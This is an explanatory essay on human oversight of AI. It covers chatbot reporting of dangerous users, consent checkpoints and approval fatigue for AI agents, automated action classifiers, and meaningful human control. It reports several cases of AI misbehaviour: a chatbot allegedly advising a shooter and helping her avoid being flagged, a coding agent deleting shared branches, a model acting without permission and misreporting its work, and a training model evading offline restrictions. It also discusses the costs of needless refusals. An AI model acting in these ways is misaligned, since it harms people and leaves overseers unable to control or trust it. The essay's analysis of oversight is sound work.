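Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because it keeps measuring the aircraft's height. OpenAI applied a similar test of imminence but then stopped monitoring. It makes sense to require imminent danger before taking control from someone, since by then there is no time for anything milder. When the step is to alert someone who can investigate, acting earlier leaves more time for a visit, a talk with the family or medical help. A serious and credible danger should sometimes be enough to justify that alert, even when nobody can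 say that an attack is near.

No one can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Castanet notes that the police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. Reading descriptions of gun violence might have changed how they saw those visits, or they might have filed the report and done nothing more.

In September 2026, the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The magazine didn't disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), the chatbot described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her on how to avoid being flagged. A second article, in November, added that the chatbot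 had praised a homemade ammunition device and suggested improvements. If the chats are genuine, ChatGPT failed to refuse these requests, a much milder step than calling the police. Refusing would have revealed nothing to anyone, so concern for privacy can't excuse the failure.

### A therapist's duty to protect

American law has dealt with a similar problem for therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they held him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

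In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. This duty applies when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps.

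The case resembles OpenAI's in an important respect, in that someone says something alarming in confidence and whoever hears it may be the only one able to warn the people in danger. The court decided that protecting those people outweighed confidentiality. The danger had to be serious but did not have to be imminent, which matters because Poddar waited two months and the Tumbler Ridge shooter more than seven.

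But a therapist knows the patient's name, spends hours with them, notices changes in mood and can arrange hospital care. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews in March 2026 that a psychiatrist forms an opinion about a person while talking to them, whereas AI systems are "just literally having the conversation". He concluded that companies need a separate system to detect danger. Once OpenAI's staff have read a flagged chat, someone has formed an opinion, so the difference from a therapist is smaller, but it is still large because the reviewer knows the user only from text.

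The victim in *Tarasoff* was also someone the therapist could identify. Under a later California law, therapists can be liable for failing to protect someone only if a patient has communicated a serious threat to them against a reasonably identifiable victim. If the June chats described shootings without naming anyone, even a therapist who heard the same things might not have been liable under that law.

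The case also shows that reporting someone to the police does not always prevent harm. The psychologist reported Poddar, and officers saw him in person. A company that sends a report and closes the case may have followed its own procedure without making anyone safer.

### Small error rates and hundreds of millions of users

A therapist might have a few dozen patients, while O'Leary put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week, or 150,000 of every 100 million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

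Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 142,500 people and misses 7,500, but it also flags almost a million others, so seven out of eight flags are mistaken. Detecting rare dangers on the road has the same problem. This error rate may be acceptable if the chatbot responds to each flag only by giving a helpline number, but a million needless calls to relatives every week would be intolerable.

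The 0.15 per cent figure is uncertain. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. If its method wrongly counted one user in 1,000, and nobody corrected for this, two-thirds of the 0.15 per cent would be errors. The figure also does not measure how many people will harm themselves, since someone can write explicitly about suicide and never attempt it.

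Planned violence against others is presumably much rarer, which makes human review essential. Take some invented numbers for 100 million users in one week:

| Stage | People planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Before any screening | 100 | About 100 million |
| Flagged by the automated system | 90 | 100,000 |
| Reported to the police after review | 80 | 1,000 |

Even though these reviewers dismiss 99 per cent of the innocent cases, the police get about 12 needless reports for each real one, and the reviewers miss 20 dangerous people. At ten minutes per conversation, the reading alone would occupy more than 400 full-time staff. For half the reports to be correct, the reviewers would have to dismiss 99.92 per cent of the innocent cases while still reporting the same 80 real ones.

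People who read only fragments of a stranger's life can't be expected to judge that person precisely. When OpenAI asked mental health clinicians whether its models' replies in difficult conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Judging a reply is arguably easier than judging a user, because the whole reply is on the page.

### Measuring missed dangers and needless refusals

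OpenAI has published more about missed dangers than about needless interventions. In October 2025 it reported that its new GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. An automated system scored the responses. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to cause mistakes, so the remaining 9 per cent is weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

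Chatbot safeguards are particularly weak in long conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its safety rules. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had already sued the company. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* describes their claims that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI had intentionally weakened its safeguards. OpenAI has since said that a court has coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

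OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in simulated long conversations where the danger emerged slowly, safe responses improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm but by only 16 per cent for harm to others. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how often the model still fails. An improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent.

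Needless refusals are harmful too. A refusal can leave a nurse without a dose, a survivor of abuse without anyone to talk to, or a frightened parent searching elsewhere while a child is ill. Anthropic's constitution says that excessive caution has real downsides and that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe. OpenAI checked whether its 2026 changes made ordinary conversations worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between the old and new replies. That is reassuring about everyday requests, such as recipes and homework, but needless refusals are most likely close to the threshold, when people with innocent reasons ask about poisons, weapons or grief. An average over everyday chats could hide a serious problem with those questions.

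False reports can do lasting damage. Leyton-Brown cites automated searches for child abuse images that caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath, and no-fly lists that blocked innocent travellers who then struggled to get their names removed. He expects more mistaken flags as OpenAI strengthens its reporting. He is probably right unless detection also improves, because applying looser criteria to the same evidence will flag more innocent people as well as more dangerous ones.

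### The price of being watched

Monitoring has a downside even for people the system never flags, because they write knowing that a stranger might read their messages. Altman argues that conversations with an AI should be protected like those with a doctor or lawyer, and says OpenAI is developing features to keep data private even from its own employees. The company can't offer complete secrecy and also promise to notice a threat, and he makes exceptions for automated monitoring and for human review of the most critical risks.

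*OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reports that heise online's journalists asked OpenAI whether it scans every conversation. The article also raises the question of which country's police OpenAI would inform. This matters because the same message could lead to a welfare check in one country and a prosecution in another. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, which answers the question for Canada.

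To detect danger that builds up slowly, a chatbot has to remember more about people. OpenAI uses what it calls safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when they bear on a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score implies that some notes contain errors, and an error can affect how ChatGPT treats the person in a later conversation about something else.

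Monitoring can also discourage people from seeking the help it is meant to provide. In *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark dissented partly because he expected patients to avoid treatment or hold back if therapists might report them. A suicidal user who fears being reported can stop mentioning suicide, or switch to an unmonitored model that runs on their own computer. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because people who stay silent leave no record. The risk is a strong argument for telling users plainly what triggers a report, as therapists often do at the first session.

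### What the law asks for

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that it isn't human. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help.

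California's SB 243, as enacted, requires such chatbots to point users to help, one of the mildest steps, and leaves companies to decide whether to tell anyone else. ConsumerAffairs wrote that lawmakers had also required the chatbots to notify parents or authorities in some cases, but the law contains no such duty.

The law still encourages companies to lower their thresholds for showing a helpline number. An injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while someone shown a number they didn't need has no comparable claim. That is sensible for a measure that burdens users so little. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but a high number could mean either that many people were in danger or that the detector flags every sad message.

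Canada is considering a stronger measure. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's then premier, David Eby, said OpenAI would work with the province to seek a national standard for reporting problematic interactions. In September 2026 the province and a local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in California. They allege that the company knowingly failed to warn of the danger and released a defective product, according to The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police before Tumbler Ridge*. No court has ruled on either claim. Eby's party has since lost power, and in November his departing attorney general called on the incoming premier to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing for changes to the Criminal Code.

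If a legal duty to report carried heavy penalties for every missed attacker and none for needless reports, C in the cost formula would be close to zero for the company, and so would its threshold for reporting. The company would send the police nearly every doubtful case, and officers might start to ignore the reports, as doctors often ignore drug alerts. Requiring companies to publish how many of their reports turned out to be baseless would give them at least some reason to be careful.

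## AI agents: when the machine does the work and must stop to ask

An AI agent asked to pay the month's invoices may also update a supplier's bank details, email a customer and delete files that look like duplicates. In a car with emergency braking, the person drives and the machine steps in when needed, but an agent acts by default, so keeping people in control means deciding which of its steps need their consent. Requiring consent for every step would leave people constantly clicking "approve", while requiring none would mean they learn about the deleted files only afterwards.

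### Matching consent to risk

In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, Liqian You and Jianlong Zhou (2026) sort a system's steps by how routine they are and how serious a mistake would be. The system carries out routine, low-risk steps by itself and shows what it did. If a mistake in a routine step would be more serious, the system still acts, but the person can review or undo the result. Unusual but low-risk steps come with an explanation or a chance to review them. The system must get explicit confirmation before acting only when a step is unusual and a mistake would be serious.

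An app that helps a woman manage her tablets can send reminders without asking, because a badly timed one would only irritate her for a moment. Recording that she has taken a tablet is just as routine, but a false record could convince her daughter that her mother has taken her heart medicine when she hasn't. The app should therefore make the record automatically and let the woman undo it.

If she picks up the wrong bottle, the scheme needs some interpretation. You and Zhou class this as rare and serious, which would call for confirmation, but the app should warn her immediately without asking permission, just as a car brakes without asking. It should ask for confirmation at the next step, such as before recording that she took the unexpected tablet anyway.

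A change of dose is the clearest case for asking the patient first. It happens rarely, an error could put her in hospital, and nobody can undo a swallowed tablet. But she may not know whether the new dose is right, so a pharmacist or doctor might have to confirm it too.

A study by You and Zhou tested three versions of a prototype, using empty or placebo containers. One version asked before recording a dose, one recorded it automatically and offered an undo button, and a fully automatic one recorded it with no routine way to undo it. Of the 32 people who tried all three, 17 preferred the version with undo, 12 the version that asked, and three the fully automatic version. They also gave the version with undo the highest average score for interruption, so they didn't simply want fewer interruptions.

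These results show what people liked, but not which version prevented more mistakes, and no participant tried a dose change. Preferences also varied with people's abilities. Five of the 11 older adults interviewed preferred full automation, some because they had poor memories or struggled to press small buttons. Two of those five still wanted to confirm prescription changes themselves.

### What an undo button is worth

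Whether someone can reverse a step matters as much as how likely the step is to be wrong. Let p be the probability that the person would object to a step, L the loss if it stands, and q the small burden of answering a question. If nobody can undo the step, acting without asking causes an average loss of pL. Asking imposes only the burden q, assuming people always answer correctly, so the agent should ask when pL is greater than q. If L is 1,000 times q, the agent should ask whenever p is above 0.1 per cent.

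Now suppose that the person notices an unwanted step and reverses it in time with probability u, at a cost of r. Acting without asking then loses, on average,

p[(1 − u)L + ur].

If people catch 99 per cent of unwanted steps, and reversing one takes five times as much effort as answering a question, the agent needs to ask only when p is above 6.7 per cent. Adding the undo button reduces the expected loss as much as making mistakes 67 times rarer would. But if people notice only half of the unwanted steps, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent. An undo button therefore helps little unless people have clear feedback and enough time to use it.

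### Cleaning up old branches

Programmers have unusually good ways to undo their work, because version control software keeps earlier copies of a project's files. They also use branches, which are separate lines of changes to the same code. Some branches are only on a programmer's own computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happened when a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent looked up the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete some of them. The user may have meant only the local ones, and Anthropic regards the deletion as irreversible. The same scheme that sorts the app's steps would have told the agent to ask first:

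| Kind of step | What the system should do | Medication app | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, little at stake | Act and show what it did | Send a reminder | Search the project's files |
| Routine, more at stake | Act and allow undo | Record a dose | Edit the project's files |
| Rare and serious | Ask first | Change a dose | Delete shared branches |

In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. Asking the user would have helped identify the right job, but a user can't consent to deleting a colleague's job.

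### To act or to ask

The scheme works only if the agent asks when it should. Horvitz's office software calculated when asking was worthwhile for the user, but an agent that learns from rewards may have its own incentive to continue without asking. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a two-player game. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it.

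| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can keep or change the action, or shut the agent down |

The person can step in only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent cases in which forcing an agent to stop would be impossible or impractical, and to find out when the agent would accept oversight voluntarily.

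They prove that, under two assumptions, if acting at some point gives the agent at least as high a value as asking, it also gives the person at least as high a value. Value here means the total reward the agent or the person can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

The first assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single shared quantity Φ changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes strategy. Each value then has two parts:

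agent's value = Φ + A
person's value = Φ + B

A depends only on the person's strategy, and B only on the agent's. When the agent switches from asking to acting, A stays the same, so any gain for the agent equals the rise in Φ. The person's value changes by that amount plus any change in B.

The second assumption, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that B never falls when the agent acts instead of asking, so the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. If the agent gains 3 by acting, the person also gains at least 3.

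People sometimes benefit from being asked; an agent's questions might keep a bookkeeper familiar with her firm's spending. If the agent gains 3 by acting alone but B falls by 5 because she becomes less familiar with the accounts, she ends up 2 worse off. Keeping people skilled is one of the main reasons for leaving them in control, so the ask-burden assumption fails in some of the cases most important to human-first design.

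The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person identical rewards. The guarantee then holds by definition, because whatever is good for the agent is good for the person. The remaining difficulty is building an agent whose rewards match what the person wants.

The guarantee is weaker when the players' rewards match only approximately. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the agent's switch to acting can leave the person worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, that limit is 40. This is a worst case, but an unsafe action carried a penalty of 50 in one of the paper's experiments, so a small mismatch could remove most of the protection.

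In that experiment, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers blocked it with lava. The agent then learned by trial and error when to ask, and a simulated person learned the same way when to oversee. Unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero, although the two still used oversight on about 28 per cent of steps.

Overman and Bayati also used 144 more realistic scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. A language model played the user, and by design, a risky step always turned out safely if the agent asked and the simulated user oversaw it. The results show that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that a busy human would notice the danger.

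*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game in which the person and the AI agent each have information the other lacks. The agent can then warn the person that something may be wrong by asking a question, if the question is a credible signal, but an agent that asked before every step would give no such warning.

### Stopping an agent without ending its work

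People also need to be able to step in when the agent hasn't asked. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that such intervention should be an exception that changes the process temporarily and then lets it resume, unlike an emergency stop, which ends it.

His simplest example is a car that parks itself while the driver watches from outside. If small children come past, the driver pauses the car until they have gone. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, she can take over the steering for that manoeuvre, or tell the car to turn further from the tree this time. The automatic system then takes over again, so she doesn't have to remember to switch it back on.

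The same approach works for decisions. When an AI system recommends replacing a factory pump, the operator can reject the advice, keep a spare ready and see whether the pump lasts. She can also raise the warning threshold and check whether the system would still have predicted the real failures in old cases.

Herrmann thinks people should rarely have to intervene. If they keep correcting the same mistake, someone should reconfigure or replace the system. He also argues that people need some explanation of what the system can't do, since a driver who doesn't know that the car ignores tree roots has no reason to watch for them.

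The proposal is based on published research and worked examples, not on an experiment. Some software tasks are also harder to pause than a car. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave half the records in the old system and half in the new one. Designers therefore have to provide points where the agent can stop without breaking anything, and the agent has to check what has changed before it resumes.

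### Singapore's checkpoints

In January 2026, Singapore launched guidance on where AI agents should stop and ask. Its digital ministry called it the world's first framework with a comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents (MDDI, 2026, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). The Infocomm Media Development Authority revised the guidance in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The guidance consists of recommendations, whereas some countries make oversight a legal duty.

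IMDA's revised *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It tells organisations to consider what an agent can do, how much it decides for itself and whether anyone can reverse its actions. They should then require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

The framework describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its work afterwards.

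A limit on each payment is easy to enforce, but an agent can easily get around it by accident. If only payments above $1,000 need approval, an agent could send 20 payments of $900 to the wrong supplier without asking. A second limit on the running total would catch this.

To detect automation bias, IMDA also recommends auditing the people who give approval, including how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. Someone who approves fifty requests, each within a second, probably isn't reading them.

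### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out an individual action. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A programmer may also reject a safe plan because it is clumsy, which means the rejected plans aren't proof of careful safety checks. Because people can judge a plan as a whole, it may still be better to ask for their consent to the plan than to each of the hundred commands that follow.

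Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

That decline is better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate is. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following anyone's attention over time. The testers may also have been less careful in a test environment than they would be on their own projects.

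Even so, the results weaken the case for asking. Suppose again that L is 1,000 times q and that 1 per cent of steps are unwanted. If people caught every unwanted step, each prompt would prevent an average loss of 10q and cause a loss of q. If they catch 17 per cent, it prevents 1.7q. If they catch 5 per cent, it prevents only 0.5q, so the prompt causes more loss than it prevents. Extra prompts may also make people less attentive to later ones, as extra alerts may do in hospitals.

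Experienced users seem to move away from step-by-step approval. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of an earlier Anthropic study, use of full automatic approval rose from about 20 per cent among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40 per cent among those with at least 750. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

These trends are consistent if experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which is close to what Herrmann recommends. They may also interrupt more because they no longer get a prompt where they could object. Anthropic cautions, in text republished in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the product requires approval for each action by default. Part of the change may therefore reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences rather than growing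 trust. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

### A machine that approves another machine

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these prompts with an automated check as the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A second AI system reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at outside systems. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking the person for approval. In October the company said most of its Claude apps would follow.

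The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. In an earlier Anthropic trial on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the check needlessly blocked 0.4 per cent. Most of these needless blocks do little harm, because the agent can try something else, so a fairly low threshold for intervening makes sense.

The check did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, missing 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. A stricter first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6 per cent but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for blocking far fewer ordinary actions.

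In real-world sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested were also less common with the automated check, appearing in 2.4 per cent of sessions compared with 6.3 per cent with manual approval. However, users may have chosen different settings for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without stopping.

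Careful human review may still be better than the check, but many users weren't reviewing carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped the prompts. For those users, an imperfect check is almost certainly safer than none. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

This arrangement resembles the one Fitts and colleagues proposed for air traffic, in which equipment blocks dangerous actions by whoever is doing the work. With an AI agent, though, the worker is also a machine, and the person's control consists mainly of the original request, the settings and the few questions the agent still asks. The check therefore has to cover what the person agreed to as well as what is dangerous.

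### Where permission ends

Judging consent was harder than detecting danger. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Approval of one deletion doesn't cover the next, and a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared copy of the code.

An agent can also exceed its permission without any such ambiguity. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately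 what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision but gave no new release date. These accounts give no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how far short the model fell.

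Failures of this kind undermine every part of a scheme based on consent. Confirmation fails if the agent doesn't ask. If the agent gives a false account of its work, feedback fails, and so does undo, because nobody knows there is something to reverse. In Overman and Bayati's model, the only safeguard against an agent that acts when it should ask is to give it an incentive to ask.

The same model had become less likely to give up when a task got hard. OpenAI calls giving up in this way "model laziness". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A locked folder may be a problem the user wants the agent to get around, or a limit somebody set on purpose. An agent rewarded in training only for finishing will tend to treat both as obstacles.

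Designers can rely less on the agent's judgment by limiting what it can access, as IMDA recommends. An agent with no access to the shared server can't delete branches there, however badly it misreads a request. But these limits can have gaps. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model in training got around restrictions that should have kept it offline and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and stopping the training run took about another two and a half hours.

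## Meaningful human control and the law on human oversight

OpenAI's staff took more than two hours to stop the training run that had contacted a public chatbot. People who are able to stop a machine can still act too late to be in control of it. Philosophers, diplomats and lawmakers have spent more than a decade trying to define what counts as control, in a debate that began with weapons.

### A phrase from the debate on weapons

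Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by the following year it was central to UN talks. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three objections to autonomous weapons that led to the term. Robots may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians, or to judge whether an attack is worth the harm to bystanders. Some people think it is wrong to let any machine decide who dies, however accurate it is. And if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

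The term won wide support, perhaps partly because it left so much open. Some writers thought commanders would keep meaningful control by following NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks and choosing weapons. Others insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. An engineer designing a weapon for "meaningful human control" couldn't tell which of these standards to meet.

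The word "meaningful" at least rules out relying on a person's mere presence. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. Even a conscientious operator may have little control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that the system may show the operator only part of the situation, allow little time to decide, and present information in a way that biases the decision. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that some systems act at a speed and scale that no supervisor could follow.

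### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on philosophical work by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on when people control their own actions. Fischer and Ravizza argued that a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. A woman who stays at home because of the rain, but would go out if her child needed a doctor, controls what she does, but someone who stays at home because of a phobia that no reason could overcome does not.

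The tracking condition applies the same idea to machines. A system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander launches a weapon at a tank because the tank is shelling a village. If the crew surrenders, she no longer has a reason to attack. A weapon that tracked her reasons would break off the attack, whereas one that had locked on to the tank's shape would still destroy it, even though she launched the weapon herself.

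*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes tracking from control in ordinary engineering, which concerns how a controller's actions cause a machine to move. Tracking depends more on whether the machine's behaviour changes when the person's reasons change. Holding the wheel is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use it. That person must have what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a "proper moral understanding" (quoted in the interview study *Many roads lead to Rome*). An officer who knew what the weapon could do, and that she might have to answer for its effects, would qualify, but a clerk who signed its delivery papers wouldn't.

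Both conditions leave difficult questions open. *Many roads lead to Rome* notes that deciding whose reasons a system should track means deciding which values it should follow. A driver in a hurry and a pedestrian at the kerb have different reasons, and the tracking condition doesn't by itself determine how much weight the car should give to each. Tracing may also be too easy to satisfy, because one engineer who understood the risks might be enough, even if the people using the machine had no idea what it could do.

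### Rare intervention and meaningful control

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, shows that control doesn't always require a veto. An unconscious pilot can't cancel the pull-up, but the system still tracks the pilot's reasons, because almost any pilot would want to be saved. It also responds to the facts by comparing the aircraft's path with a terrain map. The tracing condition looks satisfied too, since engineers chose when the system should act, the Air Force decided to use it, and both can answer for those decisions. An out-of-date map could make the system fail the tracking condition without making it act more often.

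Other systems rarely intervene but still fall short of meaningful human control. The original software behind the 737 MAX accidents was meant to act only in unusual conditions, but it failed to track the reasons of pilots who didn't know it existed and were trying to do the opposite of what it was doing. It is less clear whether the software met the tracing condition, because Boeing's engineers knew about it but misjudged how pilots would cope when it went wrong.

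People can also remain in control when a system intervenes often. A modern fighter's computers constantly adjust the controls to keep the aircraft stable, and trained pilots expect this.

| | Probably under meaningful human control | Probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely intervenes | Auto GCAS with an unconscious pilot | The original 737 MAX software |
| Constantly intervenes | A fighter's flight computers | Steering assistance that follows old lane markings, unknown to the driver |

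Rare intervention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. It often helps, because a needless intervention usually means the system has failed to track what the person was doing and why. But rare intervention can also make a system harder to understand. A driver whose car has braked by itself once in ten years has had little chance to learn what it will do next time.

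### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system and everyone responsible for it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what one person needs in order to oversee a machine effectively, which they take to mean reducing risk. They give four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
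- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose an action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk.

The right kind of causal power depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, but for software that assesses university applications, it might be enough if the overseer can disregard its recommendation and report problems to the developer. A disconnected stop button gives no causal power. Epistemic access doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the person knows enough to act.

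Self-control depends on the job as well as the person's character. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that an ordinary person can't help daydreaming, the overseer lacks self-control in this sense because of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to designing such jobs and recommends stimulating tasks and some autonomy. It acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, though satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

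Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A saboteur who understands a system and can stop it is responsible for what happens if he doesn't, but we wouldn't call him an effective overseer. This account is less convincing as a guide to results, because even a capable, well-meaning overseer can make a mistake.

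The case of the unconscious pilot shows how oversight differs from meaningful human control. He has no causal power, epistemic access or self-control during the pull-up, so he isn't overseeing the system. It can still satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions, because other people made the important decisions beforehand. Requiring an effective overseer at every moment would rule out a machine whose main purpose is to act when its user can't.

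### Prevention and review

Lawmakers often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes distinguishing them. It defines control as preventing failures before or during a system's operation, and oversight as work done afterwards, or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair the damage or give people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control.

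A car that brakes before a collision is exercising control over what the driver does, while a regulator that later investigates complaints of false braking is exercising oversight. Oversight works much better for some harms than for others. A bank can reverse many fraudulent payments after discovering them, but reviewing a fatal crash can't undo it.

Manheim and Homewood don't fully separate oversight from control, because they also describe a form of "active oversight" in which a person watches in real time and intervenes. Whether someone is overseeing a system or controlling it can also depend on what counts as the system. If a worker rejects faulty products at the end of an automated production line, a manager could describe the worker as overseeing the line or as one of its controls.

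Their practical advice applies under either description. A company shouldn't claim that a system is under control merely because a person is involved. It should state which risk that person reduces, what assumptions this depends on and how it could fail, and it should recheck those assumptions when the use changes. For example, a car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain may be acceptable for carrying adults, but not for driving children to school.

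### Article 14, duty by duty

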